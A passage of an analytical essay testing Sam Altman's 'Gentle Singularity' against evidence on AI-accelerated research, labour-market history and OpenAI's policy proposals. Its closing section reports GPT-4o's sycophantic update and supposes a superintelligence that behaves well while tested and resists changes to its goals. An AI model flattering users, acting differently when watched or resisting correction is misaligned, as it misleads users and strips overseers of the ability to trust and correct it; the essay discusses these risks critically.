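Here S is the speed-up in overall progress, u is the speed-up in researchers' work, and g₁ and g₂ are the normal growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Ord's figures of fourfold and threefold growth a year make g₁ about 1.39 and g₂ about 1.10, the natural logs of 4 and 3. Overall progress becomes twice as fast if researchers work 10 times as fast, and about 5.4 times as fast if they work 120 times as fast.

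On this reading, Altman's decade of research in a year is less dramatic than it sounds, and Anthropic may already be close to it. Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that the company's researchers have sped up roughly tenfold, because easy discoveries also run out sooner when everyone works faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. A separate calculation by METR (2026) gives a lower estimate. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the code is as good as before, a standard economic model puts the gain at the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

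OpenAI published its own figures in September and November. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its use of coding agents has also grown rapidly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures the value of that use at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

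But the amount of AI use doesn't show how much faster research is going. OpenAI's research staff ran 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this number counts hours of running time, and an agent can run for hours and find nothing. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind such measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

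In the November figures, the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. This makes the "intern" of September look less independent than the name suggests, though it can contribute to a task of several days if someone directs it.

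Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organizational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International (2026). The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while an interview is also a chance to promote the company. But the effect may only have been starting to show in October.

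So AI probably doubled the pace at one leading company and had little measured effect at another. Both results are far below the 120-fold speed-up Altman imagined. But METR found no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further, and a twofold speed-up is about what we should expect early on if faster research produces better AI that speeds up research further.

### Will the speed-up feed on itself?

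The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects it by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027, because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, AI struggled with school math competitions. It has since solved, in 88 hours, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward.

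Patel thinks AI research suits machines even better. Ord had objected that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking profound questions or opening up new fields. Mathematicians care about those things because they want to understand, but an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, which it can measure. Patel argues that much progress comes from persistence and from combining known ideas. A friend of his who works in AI believes that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

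Critics replied that choosing what to measure is difficult, because a system trained to raise a score may learn to raise it without becoming more capable. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel suggests measures that would be harder to game, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He also argues that an AI could start recursive self-improvement while being mediocre at most jobs, as long as it is excellent at AI research. Researchers would then use it to build something more general. He expects a single year to bring as much progress as the roughly six years from GPT-3 to GPT-6. Altman's essay allows for such a year, but his word "gentle" doesn't suit it.

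Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, agrees with more of this than the title of his essay, *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), suggests. He expects AI to surpass people at engineering large computing systems within a few years, and thinks that in two or three years it could automate research on the first stage of training for today's kind of model. But he writes that this "will not make our models dramatically different in nature". Engineers can measure how many tokens a chip processes per second, so agents can increase it, up to the hardware's limit. Lambert thinks they could make most of these gains in a few years. After that, companies would need new chips, which take longer, and good ideas would be scarcer than good code.

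Patel and Lambert therefore disagree mainly about what kind of idea the next big advance will require. Faster engineering will find it if it recombines things already in the literature, as the transformer did in Patel's account. If it requires a kind of insight that nobody knows how to score, AI will make today's models much cheaper but won't produce the advance.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who had already argued against an imminent takeoff in September, tests the forecasts against what AI does at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time, judging by their benchmark scores, with the length they manage on work inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of rapid takeoff,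 are off by factors of more than 100.

Naam's comparison is a serious problem for Patel because it includes the research that Patel expects AI to take over. But a constant 33-fold gap would only delay a takeoff by about twenty months, the time needed for five doublings at four months each. Naam's more important finding is that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast. Even if the agents are improving as fast as expected, the figure could grow slowly because researchers give them harder work as they improve, which lowers the success rate. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

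The curves don't settle the question yet either. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, including straight lines, exponentials and hyperbolas, to four measures of AI ability. It tested how well each curve, fitted only to earlier data, predicted the following six months. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, whose scores rose two to three times as fast. That suggests progress sped up once, after a new technique arrived in 2024. But several accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, and the test came half a year before METR's findings.

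A growth rate can also rise without any feedback. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger share of the total. The sum of two exponentials can look like the start of a hyperbola, but its growth rate levels off at that of the faster one.

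The sceptics make the best case for Altman's gentle transition, but he may not want to accept their reasoning. If Lambert is right, the curve stays smooth because AI never becomes generally superintelligent. Altman, however, predicts a smooth curve that leads to superintelligence, space colonies and the discovery of unimaginable things by 2035. Most of the conditions that would make this happen on schedule, such as rapid automation of research and few bottlenecks, would also bend the curve upward.

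### Is the calm so far evidence of calm to come?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought Altman had drawn the wrong lesson from the quiet of mid-2025. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he called that quiet the "calm before the storm", or "how exponentials work". He argued that only superintelligence itself would make the world strange, so being close to building it wouldn't. When people say that the singularity hasn't hit anyone hard yet, he replies that this "doesn't bear on the question at all".

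For the two curves in the table, he is nearly right. Someone in year two would report calm whether growth was exponential or hyperbolic, so that calm can't favour either theory. The public also sees only part of the curve, and a person could use ChatGPT every day without knowing that research had sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is hard to see in Anthropic's released models and much clearer once METR adds the unreleased ones.

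Altman's defenders can still make a good case from bottlenecks. Even very fast researchers have to wait for experiments and chips. In Cotra's simplified model, they would have to work 120 times as fast for progress to become 5.4 times as fast. Progress is therefore unlikely to jump suddenly from its normal rate to a hundred times that, and people should see a twofold speed-up, then a fivefold one, before anything more extreme. If that is true, the absence of any speed-up is evidence that no explosion is about to happen.

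This argument was reasonable in June 2025, when nobody had measured a clear speed-up from AI research. It has since become harder to defend, because METR has found roughly the twofold speed-up that should precede an abrupt transition. The estimate could be wrong, and growth could level off at this pace. But anyone who was reassured by the absence of this warning sign in 2025 should take it seriously now that it has probably appeared.

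The bottlenecks also give only limited reassurance about safety, because a smooth increase in AI's abilities could still carry it past the point where people can correct its mistakes. Smoothness helps only if people use the time to notice problems and respond, rather than assume that steady progress will stay harmless. Sudden progress can also be harmless. AI's advance in mathematics in 2026 was abrupt by almost any standard, but the proofs themselves put nobody in danger.

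### From "event horizon" to "eve"

Altman's black hole metaphor weakens his argument. An astronaut who falls into a large enough black hole feels nothing unusual on crossing the event horizon. The tidal force, which is the difference in gravity's pull between head and feet, eventually kills the astronaut. In the simplest case, it grows with the inverse square of the time left before the singularity, so it quadruples each time the remaining time halves. This growth is smooth and hyperbolic. The astronaut should expect an uneventful crossing, and it gives no clue about how the fall will end.

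In June 2025 Altman used the image of an event horizon to suggest that the decisive moment had passed with surprisingly little drama. By December 2026 he was placing that moment in the near future. Stanciuc quotes him as telling the podcast's hosts that "the SF crowd" (people in San Francisco's AI industry) "is right that we are on the eve of the singularity". Nothing can turn back after crossing an event horizon, so the newer image leaves more room for decisions. Altman now wants people to agree on common limits to how fast AI improves itself, a position he reached with regret.

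He also expects the changes to arrive less evenly than "one smooth curve" implies. On the podcast, he said the next generation of models could invent things that were previously impossible to invent, from new chips to space elevators. He thought the order would probably be "very unpredictable" but the trend seemed certain. A trend can be smooth on average even if people experience the individual events as sudden. In the clip that the podcast's producers posted, he asks how we are supposed to live through the singularity and what daily life will be like. He had answered those questions in his June 2025 essay with "impressive but manageable".

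## Can people and institutions adapt as fast as the essays assume?

Altman expects the coming years to feel manageable because people, as Altman puts it in *The Gentle Singularity*, are "capable of adapting to almost anything". That claim combines four assumptions:

- People quickly get used to new tools.
- Workers who lose their jobs to AI find other work worth doing.
- AI makes society rich enough to afford policies that used to be out of reach.
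- Governments, schools and employers change gradually, and soon enough to help.

Some of these claims could be true without the others. For example, people could adopt chatbots within months while governments take decades to help the workers chatbots replaced.

### Getting used to the tools

The evidence supports Altman's assumption that people adopt AI tools quickly, and few technologies have spread as fast. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of American adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, and the share who never used it at work fell from 58% to 45%.

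But people can start using a tool long before they understand what it can do. Altman wrote of AI in June 2025 that "most of us are pretty used to it". Mowshowitz, who writes about AI for a living, replied that even he hadn't found time to work out what the latest models could do for him. Regular use hasn't made Americans like AI more. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that more people were using chatbots but that views of AI leaned negative, even among younger adults. Gallup found that attitudes had improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young people.

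### The lamplighter and the farmer

Altman uses history as evidence that displaced workers will be all right. He notes that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter, and that a farmer from a thousand years ago would think we had "fake jobs".

The writer Erik Hoel thinks the lamplighter is a particularly bad choice. *In the Light of Victory, He Himself Shall Disappear* (Hoel, 2025) describes how fond people were of lamplighters. Maria Susanna Cummins made one the rescuer in her 1854 bestseller, parents taught their children to say "God bless the lamplighter!", and Robert Louis Stevenson wrote an essay against the electric lamps that replaced them. This is evidence that the public missed lamplighters, but it doesn't show whether the lamplighters themselves ended up worse off, which matters more here.

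Altman imagines a lamplighter who could see today's prosperity, but a real lamplighter had to pay the rent in the year his city switched to electricity, so the example doesn't show how quickly workers can adapt. His farmer example has the same problem over a longer period. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900 and under 2% in 2000, but much of that change happened because farmers' children took other jobs, and few farmers had to retrain in middle age.

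Altman's point about "fake jobs" is still reasonable. People do find meaning in work that their ancestors would have thought frivolous, and he may well be right that they will again. He was also more careful in a 2025 interview than in the essay. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman*, he repeated the farmer argument but admitted to "some short-term worries" about the transition. Historians and economists have studied in some detail how long such transitions last and who bears the losses.

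### Thirty years without a raise

Altman calls job change after the industrial revolution "a good recent example" of how people adapt. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) compared output per worker in Britain during the industrial revolution with real wages, meaning pay adjusted for the cost of living. He named the gap between them after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s.

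| Period | Yearly growth in output per worker | Yearly growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Between 1800 and 1830, as the famous inventions spread, output per worker rose by about 21% while real wages stayed flat. Someone who started work at fifteen in 1800 was forty-five before they began to rise. Capital's share of national income grew from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to more than 40% in the middle of the nineteenth.

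Allen argues that the pause in wage growth was part of how the economy grew. New machines raised the demand for capital, and with it profits, much of which factory owners saved and invested in more machines. By about 1860 there was enough capital to put the new technology to full use, and wages then rose with productivity. Real wages grew by 123% from 1840 to 1900, faster than output per worker, so Altman is right about the long run.

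Other historians dispute parts of this. Gregory Clark believes that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen's figures show, which would make workers the winners. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, used newer data and found that labour's share of national income changed little. Wages kept up with productivity when he measured them against the price of the goods workers made, but lagged when he used the price of the goods workers bought. Crafts concludes that economists who want an example of labour-saving technology badly hurting labour's share "must look elsewhere".

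If Crafts is right, the industrial revolution is a poor guide to how AI might divide income between workers and owners. It is still a warning about adaptation, because a family's living standard depends on the prices it pays for goods such as bread. On both Allen's and Crafts's accounts, workers' living standards rose more slowly than their output.

In Allen's model, the recovery after 1840 also depended on mills needing people to run them, so more machines eventually made workers more valuable. More AI agents might not do the same if they can supervise each other.

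### Telephone operators and factory towns

National averages can't show what happened to particular people. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross traced individuals in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), a study of telephone operators. In the early twentieth century, connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the country's network. It converted cities at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities that had just automated with similar ones that hadn't yet.

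When automation eliminated most telephone operators' jobs in a city, young women who reached working age afterwards were as likely to have a job as those who had reached it before. More of them became secretaries or typists, or worked in restaurants and other services. But Feigenbaum and Gross used census records to follow women who were already operators, and found that ten years later they were more likely than operators elsewhere to be in a lower-paying occupation or out of work.

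David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found something similar when they studied a larger shock, the growth of Chinese imports. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), they divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and estimated how exposed each was, based on what its factories made. To separate China's growing strength from changes in American demand, they used the growth in eight other rich countries' imports of the same Chinese goods. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to competition from China.

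Economists had expected workers who lost factory jobs to move to other towns or industries. But Autor, Dorn and Hanson reported in a 2016 review that wages and employment in the hardest-hit places stayed low for at least a decade. *Places versus People* (2025), which they wrote with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, uses records of individual workers up to 2019 and calls the adjustment "generational". The number of jobs in those places had more than recovered by 2019, but the new jobs, many of them in lower-paid services such as retail and hospitality, went mainly to people who had been too young to work when the factories closed, along with immigrants and college graduates.

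This study also bears on Altman's idea that growing wealth will make better policy possible, because the United States could afford to help workers hurt by trade and mostly didn't. Economists had long argued that trade would make the country richer, so the winners could compensate the losers and still be ahead. Congress had created a programme to help the losers, Trade Adjustment Assistance, in 1962. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that extra government benefits replaced only around a tenth of the earnings lost in exposed places. Almost none of that money came through Trade Adjustment Assistance, and far more came through disability benefits.

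Imports aren't the same as automation, and AI may spread its effects more evenly than Chinese furniture did, since accountants are less concentrated in particular towns than furniture makers. But the operators and the factory workers had time to adapt, which AI may not allow. AT&T didn't convert its last manual exchange until 1978. Losey makes the same objection to Altman's first essay in *Can AI Really Save the Future?*, arguing that incremental growth cushioned earlier changes in technology and that AI may move too fast for existing systems.

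### What if AI can do the new jobs too?

Altman's strongest historical argument is that technology creates kinds of work nobody had imagined. *New Frontiers*, a study by Autor and several colleagues that OpenAI linked to in its own paper on jobs, found that about 60% of Americans in 2018 worked in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, economists who study automation, describe a race between two effects. Machines reduce the demand for labour by taking over some tasks, while new tasks in which people have the advantage restore it.

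Earlier machines took over existing tasks but couldn't learn new ones. The mechanical switch, for example, put telephone operators out of work but couldn't learn to type letters. Altman, however, predicts systems that can do nearly all intellectual work, plus robots that can run a supply chain. New tasks would still appear, but AI might learn them as quickly as people could.

A simple calculation shows why speed matters even if new jobs never run out. Suppose a worker needs r years to train for an occupation, and AI takes it over T years after the training starts. The share of those years that the worker spends doing the job is

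(T − r) / T

If retraining takes two years (r = 2) and the new occupation lasts forty, the worker has 95% of the occupation's life left after training. That share falls to 80% if the occupation lasts ten years, to 50% if it lasts four, and to zero if it lasts two, because the job disappears just as the worker finishes training. Most people would stop paying for the training long before the share reached zero.

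The writer Noah Smith set out a respectable economic reply in 2024. Even if AI is better than people at everything, its owners will use their limited computing power where it earns the most. That leaves other work for people, just as a lawyer who types fast still hires a typist. Economists call this comparative advantage. It ensures that people have something to do, but not that the pay is good. The argument also depends on AI being scarce. Altman wants intelligence to be "too cheap to meter", and the closer he gets to that, the less anyone would need to pay a person for work that AI can do.

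That leaves the work we want from people because they are people. Altman writes that we are "hard-wired" to care about what other people think and do, and that we don't care very much about machines. He still held this view in 2026, when he said he couldn't imagine handing over his own dealings with people to an AI, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' Predictions*. Chess is evidence for this view, since people still watch humans play even though computers have been better than the world champion since 1997.

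But very few people make a living from chess. Care work employs far more people, and perhaps no job depends more on human contact. American home health and personal care aides earned a median of about $35,000 in 2024. A preference for human company could keep many people employed without making them prosperous, unless customers had much more money to spend or governments added to the workers' wages.

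### Is AI already taking jobs?

When Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, unemployment among recent college graduates in the United States had reached an unusually high 5.8%, with the problem concentrated in fields such as finance and computer science, according to a New York Times report that Hoel quotes. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring at technology companies could have had the same effect, so the rise alone doesn't show that AI was responsible.

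Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen tried to separate these causes in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025). They used monthly records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of young software developers was down almost 20% from its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

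The 13% figure comes from comparing workers inside the same company, so a hiring freeze that affected everybody there can't explain it. The pattern also held when the researchers left out technology companies. Employment of young people fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do the work for them, and didn't fall in the same way where people mostly use it to help them do the work.

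Other researchers found very little effect on the labor market. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including teachers, accountants and programmers, and matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they reported that chatbots saved users about 3% of their time. They ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 1%. In October 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption across the American economy in the 33 months since ChatGPT came out. The mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet arrived.

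These findings can all be true. A company that stops hiring juniors doesn't reduce the pay of its existing workers, so a study of those workers would miss the change. Young people in exposed occupations are also too small a group to move national totals much. A March 2026 study by Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory fits this reading. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but some signs that companies had slowed their hiring of young people for exposed jobs.

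If that is right, AI is affecting different people from the ones Altman expected. In the payroll data, graduates are having trouble finding jobs while older workers are keeping theirs. But Altman said in August 2025 that if he were graduating from college then, he would feel like "the luckiest kid in all of history", because the young are best at adapting (Fortune, 2025). He was more worried about a 62-year-old who didn't want to retrain.

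When telephone operators' work was automated, young women went into other jobs. A fall in the number of young people entering jobs exposed to AI could likewise be the start of a healthy adjustment, but only if they are finding good jobs elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that total employment kept growing after 2022, while employment growth among the young stalled.

Altman has changed his mind about the size of AI's effect on jobs. He used to say that AI would "probably replace most of the jobs people do today". *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen* (Schneid, 2026) reports that by May 2026 he was "delighted to be wrong" and no longer expected the kind of jobs apocalypse that some of his competitors talk about. Only two months earlier, he had said he was "not a long-term jobs doomer" but hadn't played down the difficulties of the immediate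 future (Fortune, 2026).

His relief may be premature. The payroll, Danish and Yale studies are good evidence that chatbots didn't cause mass unemployment, but they came before most of the agents' gains on the Remote Labor Index. Companies take time to reorganize around a new tool, so even a large effect from the newer agents would barely show in employment statistics yet.

### A profession that changed in months

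Mathematics shows best what happens when AI becomes good at a profession's central task. In May 2026 an AI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. More results followed in August and September, and in October OpenAI released over 700 solutions to open problems. Even leading experts misjudged the speed. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), Terence Tao, one of the most respected living mathematicians, estimated that people and AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis together in about 2050. A mathematician at Anthropic proved it with Claude a month after he made that estimate.

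*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), a survey by three MIT graduate students, collected 268 responses from young mathematicians between 17 September and 8 October. About 85% came from graduate students and the rest from postdocs. 69.9% of respondents said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had gone down over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected it to be harder to find an academic post, and DeepTech reports that more than three-quarters felt less motivated to do research.

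The students warn against treating this as a rigorous study. They spread the questionnaire through email lists and word of mouth, and people who were worried may have been more likely to answer. Respondents who reported a lower chance of staying also hadn't necessarily decided to leave. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, and everyone answered before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved, so the mood may well have worsened since.

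The answers show why Altman's assumptions should be judged separately, since people can adopt a technology quickly and still feel that it has made their work worse. These mathematicians took up the tools quickly, and 62% of those with a subscription paid for it themselves. But more than half of those who used AI for research didn't enjoy it, and several wrote that they used it because they were afraid of falling behind colleagues who did.

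One respondent described almost exactly the problem of people moving to new tasks that AI can also learn. AI had taken over the detailed arguments, so this person spent more time on the big picture and on deciding which questions to ask, and got more done. But the respondent expected AI to overtake people at those tasks too within "the next year or so", and was "much more pessimistic" as a result. Another respondent had spent two weeks on a technical proof that was wrong, and AI immediately found a shorter one. This person then stopped looking for technical proofs and moved to conceptual work, without knowing whether that was good or bad.

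Not everyone was unhappy. One person had always wanted to know the answers and didn't mind how they were found. Another hoped that AI would end the pressure to publish constantly. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT's mathematics department offer a plan for this more hopeful future. Universities would hire people for their understanding and judgement, and test these through talks, discussion and oral examinations instead of relying on papers. Mathematicians would explain, check and organize what AI discovers.

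The profession therefore needed only months to produce a sensible proposal. Putting it into practice will take longer, because universities usually hire once a year and a doctorate takes around five. A student who started in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, would normally finish in 2027, in a field that now needs different skills from those the degree was designed to teach. Universities also have to keep paying for mathematicians. One respondent wondered whether an administrator would choose $2,000 of AI use or a $40,000 postdoc.

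Mathematics may be an extreme case, since computers can check proofs and AI companies chose it as a test of their models. Most professions will have more warning. But mathematicians are also unusually well placed to adapt, because they are highly educated, good at learning difficult things, and employable in other fields. That the change has still shaken them this badly is a reason to worry about people with fewer options.

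### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64% said so, while 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. Pew Research Center had found a similar majority in February, with 63% saying too quickly and 2% too slowly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

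Altman himself told the television host Jimmy Fallon in December 2025 that he was worried about "the rate of change", according to Fortune (2025). He said people needed time to adapt and that "you could imagine us getting that wrong". OpenAI's main way of giving them time is to release its models gradually.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to protect workers, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. Only about half gave that much importance to promoting innovation. These results matter for the assumption that institutions will respond in time, because governments act sooner when voters agree. They don't show whether people are able to adapt, since someone may dislike the pace of change and still cope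 well with it.

Voters agree much less about which party to trust on AI. In Labow's report, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Broad support for protecting workers gives politicians a reason to act, but it doesn't show which policy they should choose.

### OpenAI's "new policy ideas"

In June 2025 Altman promised that a richer world could consider "new policy ideas we never could before", but he didn't name any. That September, in *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* (2025), OpenAI concentrated on training people to use AI and declined to predict how many jobs there would be by any date. Its 13-page paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, released on 6 April 2026, went well beyond training.

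Its central idea is a public wealth fund that would own a share in the growth AI brings and pay the returns to all citizens, whatever their existing wealth. OpenAI also suggests changing what governments tax. Many governments get much of their revenue from taxes on wages, so automation could shrink it just as more people needed help. The Decoder lists higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings among the proposals. *OpenAI unveils New Deal blueprint for superintelligence* also lists a "robot tax" on companies that save a lot of money by replacing workers.

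OpenAI also wants employers to try a four-day, 32-hour week with no cut in pay, so that workers receive some of the gains from AI as free time. It wants governments to treat access to AI, like literacy or electricity, as something people need to take part in the economy. It proposes safety nets that expand automatically when measures of job displacement get bad enough.

Altman wrote that if history is any guide, "we will figure out new things to do". But in a passage of its paper quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI acknowledges that earlier transitions brought "real disruption and dislocation" and "required proactive political choices". Its example is the Progressive Era and the New Deal, when Americans built new protections for an economy that electricity and mass production had changed. This account fits the evidence from Britain and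 from American factory towns better than Altman's does. It also weakens the idea that gradual change will be quick enough, since Congress didn't create Social Security until 1935, 53 years after Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York.

Noema called the paper more visionary than anything that public policymakers had produced. Others distrusted OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) pointed out that the paper appeared while the company faced growing competition and was preparing to go public. Nemitz (2026) was similarly critical in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*, and Fortune reported that some critics saw the proposals as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Their suspicion is understandable, but a wealth fund could be a good idea regardless of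 who proposes it.

A more practical problem is that OpenAI gives no tax rate, fund size or timetable, and doesn't say what it would contribute itself. Paying each of about 270 million American adults $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year. If the fund could safely pay out 4% of its value annually, it would need about $81 trillion to cover those payments, more than two and a half times annual US economic output. Sharing out all of OpenAI's current revenue, about $50 billion a year, would give each adult roughly $185 a year. So the policy will be affordable only after AI has produced far more wealth than it has so far, and some workers may need the money before then.

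The fund would also be national. More than five million people in India work in software and business services, much of it for foreign clients. If American companies gave that work to AI, an American fund would pay dividends to Americans, while India would lose some of the income it could have taxed to help its own workers. Altman's essays promise abundance to everyone on Earth, but the paper doesn't explain how that abundance would reach them.

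OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". It invited comments, offered research grants of up to $100,000 and opened a workshop in Washington. By 9 June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and stopped taking new ones. This is a reasonable way to begin a debate, but the ideas are still far from becoming law.

The automatic safety net is the proposal that best fits a fast transition, because Congress could agree on it in advance instead of passing a new law during a crisis. Much depends on what triggers it, and Mitchell, in *Policy Analysis*, objects that OpenAI doesn't say who would choose the thresholds. Choosing what to measure could be just as difficult. If the payroll data are a guide, AI first hurts young people whom companies never hire, and layoff counts don't include them. American unemployment insurance generally pays only people who have recently held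 a job, so a graduate who can't find a first job usually wouldn't qualify.

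## How do the essays propose to keep AI aligned and under human control?

Near the end of *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman sets out a two-step plan for superintelligence in fewer than 200 words. Developers would first have to solve alignment well enough to "robustly guarantee" that AI acts on people's collective long-term wishes, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Altman is tentative about the plan, writing that the best path "might be something like" this.

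Solving alignment before distributing superintelligence is sensible, because handing out a superintelligence that nobody can control would multiply the danger. But Altman doesn't explain how to solve alignment, or how anyone would know it was solved. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz summed up the alignment plan as "solve alignment" and asked how Altman proposed to do it.

A guarantee is also much harder to get than good test results. Suppose a model does something dangerous on a share p of its tasks. The chance that it gets through n test tasks without doing so is

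(1 − p)^n

Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. If a model passes 10,000 tests, its developer can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves on fewer than about 3 tasks in 10,000. If people gave it a billion tasks a day, it could still take up to 300,000 dangerous actions daily. Altman recognizes the problem of scale, writing that "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people" can do a lot of harm. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. A guarantee would require more than testing, such as an understanding of why the model behaves as it does.

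### Is a social media feed a good example?

Altman's one example of misaligned AI is the social media feed. He writes that its algorithms are very good at keeping people scrolling, but that they do it by exploiting something in the brain that "overrides your long-term preference". The difficulty is real because a company can't easily measure whether an app improves people's lives. It instead trains the algorithm on something it can measure, such as time spent, and the algorithm gets very good at increasing that.

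OpenAI had recently made a similar mistake. On 25 April 2025, about six weeks before the essay, it updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and encouraged bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

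That September, Altman tried to apply his own standard to Sora, OpenAI's new app for making and sharing AI videos. He wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better for using Sora, and that OpenAI would discontinue it if it failed that test and the company couldn't fix the problem. But he also wrote that Sora would help people who truly just wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", so even for a video app he hadn't settled when a company should override what people ask for.

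A feed is still far easier to control than a superintelligence would be. Mowshowitz points out that feeds are aligned with the companies that run them, and that everybody knows how to make them serve users better. Engineers can change a feed's objective or turn it off, and the feed won't resist. A superintelligence might realize that its developers were testing it and behave well until they finished. It might also resist changes to its goals, because it would be less likely to achieve its present goals if developers replaced them.

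The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about such systems for many years, regards this as the central danger. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that building one with anything like today's methods would probably end in human extinction. Their confidence is hard to justify when nobody has built such a system, but the problem they describe is real and doesn't arise with a feed.

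Mowshowitz quotes a similar objection to Altman's essay from Eli Lifland, a forecaster who worked on *AI 2027*. Lifland worried most that developers wouldn't be able to align a superintelligence with any goal, long-term or short-term. The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish replied that Altman's target seemed right, because anyone who can align an AI with people's long-term wishes can align it with something. Ladish is right about the definition, but a reader who knew only Altman's example would expect misaligned AI to be addictive and profitable, and wouldn't expect it to fight back.

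### What do people "collectively really want"?

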